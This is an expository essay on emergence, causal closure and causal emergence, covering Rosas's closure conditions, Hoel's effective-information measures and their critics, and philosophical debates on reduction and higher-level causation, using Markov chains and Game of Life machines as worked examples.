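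Even so, a level can be closed and non-trivial without being of interest to anyone. For any ten of the 40 molecules in the Ehrenfest gas, the number *z* on the left also obeys an exact law, falling with probability *qz*/40 and rising with probability *q*(10 − *z*)/40. There are about 848 million ways to choose the ten. In the review *Emergence*, McKenzie (2025) defines emergence as novelty, meaning the whole has a property its parts lack, and finds the connection between novelty and closure unclear. The ten-molecule counts suggest that closure is not sufficient for novelty.

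### What the word "causal" requires

Causal closure is defined only in terms of conditional probabilities, although its name suggests a claim about interventions. Rosas and colleagues state that it supports such claims only if X is a fully observed system, or equivalently if the observed probabilities would stay the same under intervention. Otherwise, they say, it should be read as the best guess that the available data allow. Suppose X consists of hourly barometer readings. These may predict later readings very well, but if someone pushes the needle down by hand, it will not stay there. The needle's position depends on the air pressure, which X does not include.

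This is a serious restriction outside simulations, where hardly anyone observes a whole system. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than thirty ways of scoring higher-level explanations on ten systems whose correct explanations they already knew. They also deliberately broke each explanation to see whether the scores would reflect the damage. Only scores based on interventions reliably distinguished the valid explanations from the broken ones, and only if the experimenter also intervened on the parts that the explanation leaves out.

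The theorems also assume that the system's statistics don't change over time. This is true of a gas at equilibrium but not of Rendell's doubling machine, which runs once and halts. The commuting condition still applies to that machine, though.

The complexity researcher Chris Adami raises a more basic objection in Quanta Magazine's *The New Math of How Large-Scale Order Emerges*. He is uncomfortable with the idea that a large scale could drive a small one, since "The macroscale is just degrees of freedom that you've invented." But the definitions don't require the large scale to drive the small one. They compare two ways of predicting the higher level's future, and both can predict equally well even if the number of molecules on the left doesn't push any molecule.

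### Symmetry as a source of closed levels

A definition of closure doesn't explain why any system has closed levels. Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, traces many of them to symmetry. Suppose that a set of rearrangements *g* of the states leaves every transition chance unchanged:

$$p(g\cdot x'\mid g\cdot x)=p(x'\mid x).$$

Then merging all the states that these rearrangements turn into one another always gives an informationally closed level. In the Ehrenfest gas, the rearrangements swap molecules, so merging the states that differ only by swaps leaves only the number of molecules on each side.

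Smaller sets of rearrangements give finer levels, so one symmetry produces a hierarchy of levels. Allowing swaps only within the first 20 molecules and within the last 20 gives a pair of counts, one for each group, and this pair is also closed. The total count is closed relative to both the pair and the individual molecules.

Rosas tried this on Hopfield networks of 400 neurons that stored the letters G, J and R in all eight rotations and reflections. Levels that ignored all or part of a letter's orientation predicted their own state 250 ticks later substantially better than random groupings of the same size did. This is good evidence that these levels are useful, but a direct test of closure would compare their predictions with predictions made from the neurons.

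Tracking only the count of molecules on the left can take far less computation for an observer who has only noisy measurements and would otherwise have to keep updating a probability for every possible state. (Researchers have found such sets of probabilities, called belief states, inside trained transformers.) Rosas estimates that one update for 40 molecules would take a supercomputer about fourteen days, and one for 50 molecules about forty thousand years. Updating probabilities for the count alone would take a few femtoseconds. However, the observer also reduces the measurements to a count, which loses some information about how many molecules are actually on the left.

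Rosas notes that symmetry is sufficient but not necessary for closure. In the original three-state chain, A1 and A2 are not symmetric, because swapping them would exchange the 0.5 and 0.7 probabilities of staying in the same state. Merging them is still exact.

Symmetry can also be a strong assumption. In the 2024 paper, Rosas and colleagues find that the energy of a set of magnetic spins is closed, assuming that swapping any two spins leaves the energy the same. In the usual Ising model, only neighbours interact, so a swap can change the energy. Take six spins on a ring and let the energy be the number of neighbouring pairs that point in opposite directions. The arrangements ↑↑↑↓↓↓ and ↑↑↑↑↑↓ both have energy 2, but a single flip can lower the energy only in the second. The current energy therefore does not determine the probabilities of the next energy.

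### Levels that almost close

Exact closure is rare in real systems, so it helps to know how far a level is from being closed. Liu and Zhang propose measuring this by the *closure defect*, the largest distance between the results of the two routes of the commuting condition over all the states under consideration. A level is approximately closed if its defect is within a tolerance chosen in advance.

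Suppose A2's row changed slightly, to 0.1, 0.68, 0.22. The chance of B would then be 0.20 from A1 and 0.22 from A2. A higher-level law that uses 0.21 for both has a defect of 0.01 in the chance of B. The total error over successive steps never exceeds about 0.012, because this chain's forecasts soon stop depending on where it started. In the badly altered chain, where the chances of B are 0.2 and 0.6, the best law has a defect of 0.2.

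The defect depends on which distributions are under consideration. If they are only those in which A1 and A2 are equally likely, the badly altered chain has a defect of zero. An average can also hide the problem. Averaged over the long run, knowing the underlying state of that chain adds only about 0.075 bits to a forecast of the next record, which seems negligible if one never needs to start the system in A1. For processes on networks, *Edge-based mean-field approximation of dynamics on networks* (2026) chooses the higher-level law that minimizes the sum of the squared mismatches, which also trades some errors against others.

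*Predictive Holonomy and Minimal Completion of Coarse Dynamics* (2026) treats the defect, the disagreement between the two routes, as a measurement of the state that the higher level has left out, and examines how much must be added to restore closure. Remembering one earlier reading is enough for the lamp. In the long run, remembering any number of As and Bs would not help with the badly altered chain, so the observer has to find a way to tell A1 from A2.

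A description can forecast accurately and still be incomplete. *Discovering Hidden Predictive States in Kinetic Transport* (2026) reports on a simulated system with 32 channels, in which a small set of variables was enough to predict the measured output. A larger set was needed to predict the next values of those variables, so that the model could run without further input from the lower level.

Rosas suggested to Quanta Magazine that organisms might do best when closure is slightly imperfect, because the large scale sometimes has to respond to small details. Heart muscle cells work in much the same way despite many differences in their chemistry, but a mutation in a single genetic letter can be fatal.

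Even when a level is closed, its state predicts its own future no better than the state of its parts does, because the level supervenes on them. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi told Quanta Magazine that he and his colleagues set a stricter condition for emergence, requiring "more causal information at the macro level than at the micro level."

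## Whether causes can be stronger at the higher level

In 2013, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, with Tononi and Larissa Albantakis, proposed a test for *causal emergence*, their term for when the causal relationships in a higher-level description are stronger than those in the lowest-level one. At each level, an experimenter sets the state at random and measures how much the next state depends on it. The comparison between levels uses these results, not forecasts of a running system.

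### Effective information

Suppose a system has *n* states, and the experimenter sets it to each of them equally often. *Effective information* is the mutual information between the state the experimenter chose and the state that follows. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, defines it in a form equivalent to

$$EI=\frac1n\sum_i\sum_j p(j\mid i)\,\log_2\frac{p(j\mid i)}{\bar p(j)},$$

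where $\bar p(j)$ is the chance of state *j* averaged over all *n* settings. A light switch that always works has an effective information of 1 bit, and a dial with 256 positions and 256 matching brightnesses has 8 bits. If the bulb stays dark in a fifth of the trials with the switch up, the figure for the switch falls to 0.61 bits, as Hoel notes in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective.

His simplest example of causal emergence has four states. Three of them scatter evenly among themselves, and the fourth stays put.

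| From | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Averaged over the four settings, each state has a 1/4 chance of coming next. Setting the system to any of states 1, 2 and 3 raises the chance of each of those three states from 1/4 to 1/3, which gives log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits. Setting it to state 4 raises the chance of state 4 from 1/4 to 1, which gives 2 bits. The average is (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4 = 0.81 bits.

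If we merge the first three states into one, called A, the system always goes from A to A and from 4 to 4. Since each of the two states leads to a different, certain result, the effective information is 1 bit. The merged description has fewer states but 0.19 bits more effective information.

Hoel divides the score into parts to show where the gain comes from. *Determinism* is 1 if each state has a single certain successor and 0 if the next state is completely random. *Degeneracy* measures overlap, and is high if many different states lead to the same few successors. Then

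$$EI=\log_2 n\times(\text{determinism}-\text{degeneracy}).$$

Hoel calls the difference in brackets *effectiveness*. In the scattering chain, noise alone keeps effectiveness low. The published version of the paper, *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory* (2017), adds a chain without noise, in which states 1, 2 and 3 all lead to state 1.

| | Determinism | Degeneracy | Effectiveness | log₂ *n* | Effective information |
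|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three states scatter | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 | 2 | 0.81 |
| Three states converge | 1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 2 | 0.81 |
| Either chain, merged | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Merging removes the noise in the first chain and the overlap in the second. In both, effectiveness more than doubles while the number of bits needed to name a state only halves, so their product goes up.

Hoel compares this with the codes that engineers use to send messages over noisy lines. Suppose a sender transmits a twelve-bit message through the scattering chain, with each state standing for two bits. The message takes six transitions, but the scattering garbles much of it. If the sender uses only two signals, "one of the first three states" and "state 4", the same message takes twelve transitions and arrives without errors. Hoel writes in The Intrinsic Perspective that higher levels add this kind of error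 correction to causal relationships, and that this is what emergence is.

Shannon defined the *capacity* of a line as the most information it can carry per use, over all ways of choosing the inputs. The scattering chain has a capacity of 1 bit, which a sender can reach without merging any states, by using state 4 half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time. The code makes good use of a capacity that the four-state line already has.

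### Deterministic systems

In a deterministic system, effective information is the entropy of the next state when the current state is set at random. If each of the system's *n* states has its own successor, this entropy is log₂ *n*, the highest possible value, and a description with fewer states must have less. For example, rule 150 on a ring of ten cells sends each of its 1,024 rows to a different row, so its effective information is 10 bits. The parity of the row, though a closed and informative level, has only 1 bit.

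If many states share a successor, a higher-level description can have more effective information than the lower-level one. Hoel gives the example of a network of six AND gates, each of which is on only if both its inputs were on. The network has 2.43 bits of effective information when described gate by gate and 3 bits when the gates are suitably grouped.

Life also sends many states to the same successor. On a three-by-three grid whose opposite edges join, every cell's neighbours are the eight other cells. A grid with four live cells never changes, because each live cell has three live neighbours and each dead cell has four. If three cells are live, all nine turn on at the next tick and off at the one after. With any other number, the grid is empty at the next tick. Of the 512 possible grids, 126 have four live cells, and the effective information is 3.09 bits. Merging the other 386 grids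 into a single state leaves 127 states, each of which leads only to itself, and raises the effective information to log₂ 127, or 6.99 bits.

Researchers have tried such measures on larger automata too. In 2011 David Balduzzi applied excess information, a relative of effective information, to coarse-grainings of Life and of Hopfield networks. He counts a process as emergent if a coarser description expresses it better, and he reported that the measure matched some basic intuitions about which descriptions are better. Thomas Varley measured causal emergence in cellular automata in 2020. In *Consilience in Causation* (2025), Comolatti and Hoel mention new groupings of automaton rules as one result of this research.

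The effective information test disagrees sharply with closure. In the Ehrenfest gas of 40 molecules, the number of molecules on the left is closed but has at most 5.4 bits of effective information, while the full arrangement has at least 34.6. When the three-state chain is merged exactly into A and B, its effective information drops from 0.15 bits to 0.03. But effective information is zero, as it should be, for the empty law for rule 110, since every setting of the blocks has the same result.

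Hoel accepts that causal emergence would be impossible if, at the lowest level, each state had exactly one possible successor and one possible predecessor. He considers it an open question whether physics is like that. Even if it is, he argues, the measure would still help scientists choose a scale when the lowest level they can observe is noisy or poorly understood. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but the gain would then depend on the lowest level scientists can measure.

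### Which interventions to compare

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, argues in the 2017 blog post *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)* that the higher level's gain in effective information comes from "a normalization issue". In his example with eight states, the first seven all go to state 1, and state 8 stays where it is. Effective information is 0.54 bits for the eight states and 1 bit after the first seven are merged. But the experimenter picks the merged state in half of the higher-level trials and one of its seven members in seven-eighths of the lower-level trials. Aaronson wants the two experiments to match, so that the higher-level settings summarize the lower-level ones. The gain then disappears, as it must, because anyone who knows the detailed state can work out the summary.

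The four-state chain shows what is at stake. Here is the mutual information between setting and result for both descriptions, under each choice of settings:

| How often the experimenter sets each state | Four states | A and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| States 1 to 4: 1/4 each | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| States 1 to 3: 1/6 each; state 4: 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

Within each row, the two descriptions have equal values. Hoel's gain of 0.19 bits comes from comparing the upper left figure with the lower right one. In the small Life grid, the matched comparison reverses the result. If all 512 grids are equally likely, the description with 127 states has 2.52 bits, less than the full description's 3.09 bits.

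Hoel replied in The Intrinsic Perspective. To measure how strongly a switch controls a bulb, an experimenter flips the switch up half the time and down half the time. Hoel argues that Aaronson's proposal would require the experimenter to weight the two positions by the number of microscopic arrangements that make up each. The strength of the connection would then depend on the atoms in the switch, which would bring lower-level information into what was supposed to be a higher-level experiment. He adds that a medical trial that randomises treatment is not a randomised trial of every microscopic state of the patients.

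Both are partly right. Nobody weights a switch by its atoms, and a fair trial of a treatment doesn't need to consider them. So 1 bit is a sensible measure of the control the two-state description offers, and 0.81 bits is a sensible measure for the four-state one. But an experimenter who can set all four states can also choose the settings in the second row and get the full bit. The higher score is therefore not evidence of any control that the lower level lacks. Aaronson makes a similar point about reductionism. A reductionist can say that he scratched his nose because it itched, and objects only to the idea that such causes are a problem for physics.

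Hoel thinks a better criticism would be that nobody has proved effective information to be the uniquely right measure of causation. Comolatti and Hoel address that worry by testing more than a dozen measures, from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields. Nearly all of them combine two quantities:

- The *sufficiency* of a cause for an effect is the chance of the effect given the cause.
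- The *necessity* of the cause is 1 minus the chance of the effect when some other cause is in its place.

Their model has sixteen states in two groups of eight, and the system always jumps from one group to the other. They vary the noise and overlap in the jumps between individual states, while the jumps between groups stay perfectly regular. They also try three ways of choosing settings: all states equally often, each state as often as the system visits it by itself, or only states similar to the current one. They concede that using all states equally often can lead to absurdities. For example, if a friend fails to water your plant and it dies, the Queen of England's failure to water it counts equally as a cause.

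Every measure tested showed causal emergence in some conditions. However, the preprint *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) acknowledges Aaronson's point that overall effective information shows no gain at the higher level when each state is set as often as the system visits it on its own. It adds that individual transitions can still show a gain.

This wide agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because describing an effect more coarsely tends to raise sufficiency under any choice of settings. Landing somewhere in a group is always at least as likely as landing on one particular member. In the four-state chain, for example, state 1 leads to state 1 with probability 1/3, while A leads to A with certainty. Necessity usually falls in exchange, because a broad effect is also more likely to happen without the cause. In the sixteen-state model it does not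 fall, since the only way into either group is from the other.

### Merging causes that have different effects

Setting a system to a higher-level state A means putting it in one of the lower-level states that make up A. Hoel's definition averages over these states, giving each the same weight. Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that this makes some interventions ambiguous. Their example is total cholesterol, which includes HDL and LDL. These have opposing effects on the heart, so the result of raising total cholesterol depends on which one goes up. Averaging the results gives a definite number, but the weights are arbitrary.

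One of the paper's reviewers, whose comments the journal published, was not convinced, because merging causes whose effects cancel out should lower effective information, and a search for the highest score will avoid that merger. The badly altered chain in the previous section supports this objection, since merging A1 and A2 there reduces effective information to zero.

But the search can still select an ambiguous merger. If state 3 in Hoel's four-state chain is changed to go to state 4 with probability 0.1 and otherwise scatter as before, effective information is 0.73 bits for the four states and 0.89 bits after the first three are merged, so the measure still favours the merger. Yet the effect of setting the system to the merged state, A, depends on which original state the experimenter uses. The probability of going straight to state 4 is zero from state 1 and 0.1 from state 3. Liu and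 Zhang attribute the problem to the original theory, which maximises effective information and ignores any closure defect that the chosen grouping creates. They report that later work also requires the higher-level states to predict the lower-level ones to a set accuracy.

Eberhardt and Lee also object that the result can depend on the order of operations. Suppose state 1 always leads to 2, state 2 leads to 3, and state 3 stays put. Merging 1 and 2 first gives a state that leads to 3 with chance 1/2, so the chance of reaching 3 over two steps is 3/4. Working out the two-step behaviour before merging gives a chance of 1, because both states have reached 3 by then. A higher-level causal model ought to give the same answer in either order. Eberhardt and Lee trace both problems to the averaging and to the uniform distribution, which comes from the theory and not from the system under study.

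Hoel's later work deals with much of this through a check in the supplement to *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel 2025). He starts the system in every possible state, compares the higher-level and lower-level forecasts over the next five steps, and discards any grouping for which they differ at all. This would exclude both of the mergers just described. It also makes the theory now depend on a closure test to decide which levels are candidates.

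### Explanations and causal powers

In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (2020), the philosopher Joe Dewhurst grants that Hoel's measure tracks something useful but doubts that it finds extra causes. He points out that Hoel's approach relies on an interventionist account of causation like Woodward's, which is about how scientists use causal claims to explain and control things. It doesn't settle whether a higher level has powers of its own, which is usually what people excited about causal emergence want to know.

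Dewhurst also argues that nobody can intervene on the higher level alone. By supervenience, setting the system to the higher-level state A also puts it in some detailed state, and every later effect at the higher level comes with changes at the lower one. If merging states really added causal power, he argues, we would expect a matching change among the parts, but merging changes only the description. He concludes that the emergence is epistemic, meaning that the higher level improves people's predictions and explanations, given their limits. He suggests reading Hoel's measure as a way of finding real patterns in Ladyman and Ross's sense, since it picks out the description on which interventions are most informative.

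Hoel (2026), in *Quantifying emergent complexity*, accepts that higher levels supervene on lower ones but rejects the argument that higher-level causes are therefore redundant. He replies that a level can be reducible while its gain in causal strength is not. When a thermostat reads 20°C, for example, the exact positions of the air molecules are enough to predict the reading, but unlike the temperature, they are not necessary for it, because countless other arrangements would have given the same reading.

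The thermostat example gives a good reason to mention temperature in an explanation, but it doesn't settle the question of causal powers. For the thermostat to give its reading, it is just as necessary that the molecules be in one of the arrangements that make up 20°C, and that is a fact about molecules. Comolatti and Hoel say that whether the stronger causation is more causal work, more information or more explanation depends on the measure. Dewhurst could accept that it is more information or more explanation.

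### Causal Emergence 2.0

The first version of the theory identified one best level for each system, and Hoel writes in *I figured out how to engineer emergence* (The Intrinsic Perspective) that this bothered him. A computer has circuits, machine code and applications, and it seems odd that just one of these should account for all the causation. The second version, which he published as a preprint in 2025 and in a journal in 2026, changes two things.

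It drops the factor log₂ *n* and scores each level by determinism minus degeneracy, or alternatively by sufficiency plus necessity minus 1. It also merges states step by step along a path from the lowest level upwards, and credits each level with whatever it adds to the score of the level before. In the four-state chain, a path could merge states 1 and 2 first and then add state 3:

| Level | Score | Added at this step |
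|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.41 | |
| {1, 2}, 3, 4 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| {1, 2, 3}, 4 | 1 | 0.42 |

The lowest level keeps its 0.41, so the higher levels no longer replace it.

Hoel uses these steps to separate a level's own contribution from mere compression. He argues that closure only shows that a level is a valid summary. In one of his eight-state examples, four states have the same probabilities of moving to each next state. Merging those four raises the score from 0.66 to 1, and further merging leaves it at 1. The later levels are consistent with the lowest one but add nothing to the score, so Hoel counts them as compressions without a causal role. If several levels tie for the highest score, he ends the path at the one that keeps the most states.

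He then measures how widely the gains are spread, using the entropy of each step's share of the total. This *emergent complexity* is 1.67 bits for a system in which the last merger contributes most, and 2.56 bits for a similar system with more going on at intermediate levels. (The preprint gives 2.07 for the second system.)

Hoel reports that the new score can rise even when the settings at the two levels match, as Aaronson demanded. This is possible because the score equals the mutual information divided by log₂ *n*. With the four states set equally often, both descriptions of the scattering chain have 0.81 bits, but this is divided by 2 for the first and by 1 for the second, so the score rises from 0.41 to 0.81. The new version avoids the mismatch by instead measuring how much information a level carries for each bit needed to name its states, which is close to Shalizi's efficiency of prediction.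 Higher efficiency helps anyone who has to store or use the description, but it is odd to call it additional causation.

The score also gives a strange result for deterministic automata. On a finite grid, the most detailed level with a perfect score groups two states exactly when they eventually lead to the same state at the same tick. In the small Life grid, this gives the 127 states from before. Conway designed a computer that destroys itself when it finishes. On a grid large enough for the calculation, every stage of a calculation that halts is grouped with the empty grid, so the endpoint of the path leaves out the computation entirely. Intermediate levels can still get credit for keeping the stages apart.

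### All the groupings at once

There can be more than one path to choose from. In the four-state chain, any two of the three scattering states could merge first, and the choice makes no difference. In less symmetric systems, different paths pass through different levels, and a level that isn't on the chosen path is counted as contributing nothing. Hoel listed this as a limitation of the second version.

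The follow-up, *Engineering Emergence* (2025), replaces the single path with a lattice, a diagram of every possible grouping in which a line connects each grouping to the slightly coarser ones above it. The lattice shows how the gains are distributed across all the levels. Researchers can also work in reverse and design a system so that its gains fall at chosen levels, which is the engineering the title refers to.

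Four states can be grouped in 15 ways and eight states in 4,140, so checking every grouping is impractical for a machine like Rendell's. Hoel has adapted a shortcut from linear algebra that estimates the gains without a search, but it requires the complete table of transition probabilities. Researchers who only have observations of a system rarely know its lowest-level dynamics or the right way to group its states, as the survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) points out about the original theory.

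## Reductive explanation and what counts as a law

Hoel's measures score a whole table of transitions, but people usually want an explanation of one event. Suppose a builder extends Rendell's doubling machine to signal when it has finished. Once per machine step, a glider heads towards an empty spot on the grid, and the signal that starts the next step destroys it before it arrives. When the machine halts, no such signal comes, so the glider gets through, collides with another and leaves a 2-by-2 block. One cell of that block, the "halt cell", turns on at generation 177,000 and stays on. Why did it turn on at that generation?

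One answer is to trace the causes cell by cell. The halt cell came on because exactly three of its neighbours were on at generation 176,999. Those three were on because of their neighbours at generation 176,998, and so on back to the starting pattern. Written out for all the cells in the machine's rectangle, this derivation contains about 480 billion cell values.

The other answer is that after fifteen steps the machine was in state S2 with its head on a 0, and the table's entry for that combination is to halt. Each of the fifteen steps takes 11,040 generations, as does the final lookup, for a total of 176,640, and the signal takes another 360.

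Both answers are correct. Philosophers and physicists disagree about whether the second is shorthand for the first, an improvement on it, or a competitor.

### Deriving the machine from the cells

The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the standard account of reduction, best known from his 1961 book *The Structure of Science*. On his account, one theory reduces to another if its laws follow from the other's. The higher-level theory usually has terms that the lower-level one lacks, so the derivation needs *bridge principles* to connect the two vocabularies. In the textbook case, a principle linking temperature to the average kinetic energy of molecules lets physicists derive the gas laws from mechanics.

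For the halt cell, the bridge principles are the definitions in Rendell's design, such as the definition of state S2 as a particular arrangement of gliders. The machine's table follows from these definitions together with the starting pattern and the Life rule, so Nagel would conclude that the second answer reduces to the first.

Weinberg cares less about the form of the derivation than about where explanations end. He could accept that the cell came on because the machine halted, and then ask why the machine follows its table. The answer leads to the rule and the starting pattern, which nothing within Life explains further. He grants that meteorologists need their own concepts, and would presumably grant the same to people who program Rendell's machine. He denies only that their laws are independent of lower-level laws.

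In his 1972 article "More Is Different", the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the fundamental laws but denied that scientists could therefore start from those laws and reconstruct the world. At each stage of complexity, he wrote, "entirely new laws, concepts, and generalizations are necessary" (quoted in Ellis 2020, *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts*). Anderson would agree that the rule fixes when the halt cell comes on. He would add that somebody who had only the rule would probably never think of halting, and so would not find the second answer. Weinberg has no reason to deny this. The two disagree mainly about which of these facts matters more, and in their lifetimes funding for particle accelerators depended on that question.

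Ellis makes the stronger claim that particle physics is not causally complete by itself in a digital computer, because algorithms determine the outcomes. He argues this partly from symmetry. The basic laws have symmetries that a crystal lacks, so he thinks nobody could derive the crystal's behaviour from them in a strictly bottom-up way.

We can test this argument in Life. Its rule treats all four diagonal directions alike, yet each glider travels in only one of them. The glider's initial arrangement of cells settles the direction, so the rule isn't missing anything. The doubling algorithm is likewise an arrangement of gliders in nine memory loops. Changing it changes when the halt cell comes on, so the algorithm makes a difference, but it is not an influence in addition to the cells. Ellis is right that a real computer is open to its surroundings and that its particles alone don't determine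 what a user will type, but the user and the keyboard are also made of particles.

### One kind, many materials

Fodor's objection to Nagel starts from multiple realisability. He calls every science except basic physics a *special science*, and points out that things a special science groups together may have nothing physical in common. A general bridge principle for "has halted" would have to cover arrangements of gliders, positions of relays, voltages in transistors and a clerk putting down a pencil. Fodor doubts that such an open-ended list could appear in a law of physics. He compares it with the property of being transported to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, which also appears in no law of nature.

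He would say that the halt cell came on because a machine halted, and that this explanation belongs with generalisations about machines made of any material. The derivation from the Life rule explains one instance.

That seems right about machines in general, but it is a weak objection to reducing *this* machine. Rendell's design has a single set of bridge principles, and a reductionist can offer a separate derivation for each of the other designs. These derivations would leave out only what the designs have in common.

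The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued for higher-level explanations using the example of a peg and a hole. A square peg 9 millimetres on each side measures about 12.7 millimetres from corner to corner, so it won't fit into a round hole 10 millimetres across. In Abbott's retelling, a quantum-mechanical explanation could cover only one particular peg, hole and orientation, while the geometrical explanation covers them all. Putnam thought even a correct deduction from the particles would be a terrible explanation, if it was an explanation at all. He would say the same of the 480 billion cell values, which obscure the one fact that someone asking about the halt cell needs to know.

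But geometry keeps the peg out only if the peg is rigid, and wood is rigid for physical reasons. Likewise, the answer about the machine depends on the guns continuing to fire. Putnam can treat these conditions as background only because they hold.

According to Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, the view that the best explanations need not be at the fundamental level has gradually become orthodoxy among philosophers. This view is about explanation and leaves open whether the machine's state causes anything.

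### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim thought that it could not, unless it was identical to something at the lower level. His target was the view that mental states depend on brain states without being the same thing. Applied to the halt cell, the argument runs as follows:

1. The machine's being in its halting state is distinct from any arrangement of cells, although the arrangement guarantees it.
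2. The earlier cells are a sufficient cause of the halt cell's coming on.
3. If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing distinct from that cause also causes it, unless the event is overdetermined, like the death of a man whom two bullets hit at the same moment.
4. The halt cell's coming on is not overdetermined in this way.
5. Therefore the machine's being in its halting state did not cause the halt cell to come on.

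The second premise is often controversial, and Ellis argues against it, but in Life it is true by construction. A reductionist would reject the first premise. In Rendell's machine, being in the halting state may be the same thing as having the cells arranged in one of certain ways, in which case there is only one cause, described in two ways. Fodor cannot make the same identification for halting in general.

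Most of the recent debate is about the third premise. On Woodward's interventionist account, one thing causes another if changing the first from outside would change the second. Suppose an experimenter changes the 0 under the head to a 2 just before the final lookup. The machine will write a 1, move left and halt one step later, so the halt cell will turn on 11,040 generations late. By this test, both the machine's state and the cells are causes.

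Kim would ask what the machine's state contributes once every cell is held fixed. Nobody can run that experiment, because fixing every cell also fixes the machine's state. This reply depends on a condition that Brad Weslake sets out in Robertson and Wilson's collection: experimenters must be able to set the variables in one causal model independently of one another. The machine's state and the cells that make it up therefore don't belong in the same model, where they might compete. Each can be a cause in its own model, and the third premise is false. Weslake accepts that interventionism has this consequence but thinks the consequence exposes a weakness in the theory.

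The reply works if a cause is something people could change in order to change the outcome. But Kim tended to think of a cause as whatever *produces* the next state of the grid, and only the cells and the rule do that, so the reply does not answer him.

### How much detail belongs in a cause

Stephen Yablo replies to Kim that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, meaning that it should include what the effect depended on and little else. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) recounts his example of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red targets and nothing else, who pecks at a scarlet one. Saying that the target's being scarlet caused the peck is misleading, since she would have pecked at any other shade of red. Yablo thinks the claim is actually false, and that the target's being red caused the peck.

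Being scarlet is a way of being red, so the two do not compete to cause the peck. Yablo suggests that a brain state is, in the same sense, a way of being in a mental state. The exact arrangement of 2.72 million cells would then be a way of having halted. It is too specific to be the cause, since many other arrangements would also have turned the halt cell on.

*Crimson brain, red mind* objects that the comparison with colours fails. Among other things, the comparison requires the specific versions of a general property to exclude one another, so a surface can't be scarlet and crimson all over. But a grid with two machines on it can have halted in two ways at once. This is a bigger problem for Yablo's account of how the levels are related than for proportionality, which requires only that the effect would have been the same.

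Woodward has a related idea that doesn't use the colour model. Lower-level details can matter a great deal and yet make no further difference once the value of the higher-level variable is fixed. Eleanor Knox, in the same collection, gives Katie Robertson's version in terms of probability. Let *A* be the effect, *B* the higher-level fact and *b* the detail. Then *b* matters by itself but not given *B*:

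$$P(A\mid b)>P(A),\qquad P(A\mid B,b)=P(A\mid B).$$

Let *b* be the fact that the memory loop for state S0 and symbol 1 holds its usual instruction. If that loop had held something else from the start, the run would have gone differently and the halt cell would probably not have come on at generation 177,000. But once the machine is in S2 with a 0 under its head, the contents of that loop make no difference. A missing glider in the signal's path would still make a difference, so *B* has to include the condition that the machine is intact.

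This explains why someone can answer the question without mentioning most of the cells. But it doesn't give the higher level priority, because once the value of every cell is fixed, the machine's state makes no further difference either.

The philosopher Michael Strevens turns the idea into a procedure in his 2008 book *Depth*. The procedure starts with a complete causal derivation of the event and removes every detail that isn't needed to imply that the event happens. Whatever remains made a difference. The right amount of detail depends on the question. If the question is why the halt cell came on *at all*, the procedure removes the timing, the 1111 on the tape and the number being doubled, leaving little more than a working machine that eventually halts. If the question is why the cell came on at generation 177,000, the procedure keeps the 11,040 generations per step, the fifteen steps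 and the signal's delay of 360 generations.

If removing detail improves an explanation, it is hard to know when to stop. "Either the machine halted, or two stray gliders happened to collide at that spot" is more general than "the machine halted", and the block would still have followed, but it is a worse explanation. Strevens excludes the stray gliders by requiring the remaining possibilities to bring about the effect through similar causal processes. This requirement may also exclude the generality that Putnam and Fodor valued most, since relays and gliders work very differently.

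Yablo (2001), in *Superproportionality and mind-body relations*, considers the similar worry that if unneeded microscopic detail disqualifies a cause, unneeded detail about a state's relations to its surroundings should too. For example, "the machine finished doubling two" specifies what the ones on the tape stand for, but the halt cell would have come on whatever they stood for. Yablo answers that this takes proportionality to a perverse extreme that would leave no causal relations. He is probably right, but then proportionality needs a limit that it doesn't itself provide.

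Woodward also concedes that proportionality permits coarse variables but doesn't require them. A complete list of which microstates turn the halt cell on and which don't includes all the information in the halting variable. He points out that scientists never have such complete physical descriptions in practice. They can have them in Life, so the only reasons to prefer the second answer there are that it is short, quick to use and applicable to other machines.

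### Laws as the best summary

None of this settles whether the machine's table is a *law*, because philosophers disagree about what laws are. John Stuart Mill, Frank Ramsey and David Lewis developed the *best-system* view. Imagine a record of every particular fact in the history of the world, with nothing in it about what had to happen. People could organise these facts into many systems of axioms. A complete list would be as strong as possible but hopelessly complicated, and a single vague axiom would be simple but say almost nothing. The laws are the generalisations in the system that best balances simplicity and strength. (If the system includes chances, they must also fit the observed frequencies.)

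On this view a law is a kind of compression, but unlike a minimum-length description, the best system needn't reproduce every fact. If the history of a Life grid were the whole world, the rule would be a law, because it takes 18 bits to state and excludes nearly every possible sequence of states. Adding the starting pattern would let us recover the whole history, but it would usually make the system much more complex, so the pattern is a plain fact and not a law.

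As with description length, the result depends on the language. Lewis imagined a predicate F that applies to everything in the actual world and to nothing else. "Everything is F" is a single short axiom that implies all the facts. To exclude axioms like this, Lewis required them to use only *natural* properties, such as mass and charge. In Life the natural properties would presumably be "on", "off" and "next to".

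The law of the glider's motion follows from the rule, so the best system includes it without an extra axiom. The machine's table is harder to classify. Michael Townsen Hicks, also in that collection, describes how Ramsey ranked laws by what is needed to derive them. The basic laws come first, then what follows from those alone, and then what follows from the basic laws together with some "robust" facts about how things began. The glider's law is in the second group. The claim that the machine on this grid follows its table could only be in the third, because it depends on the starting pattern.

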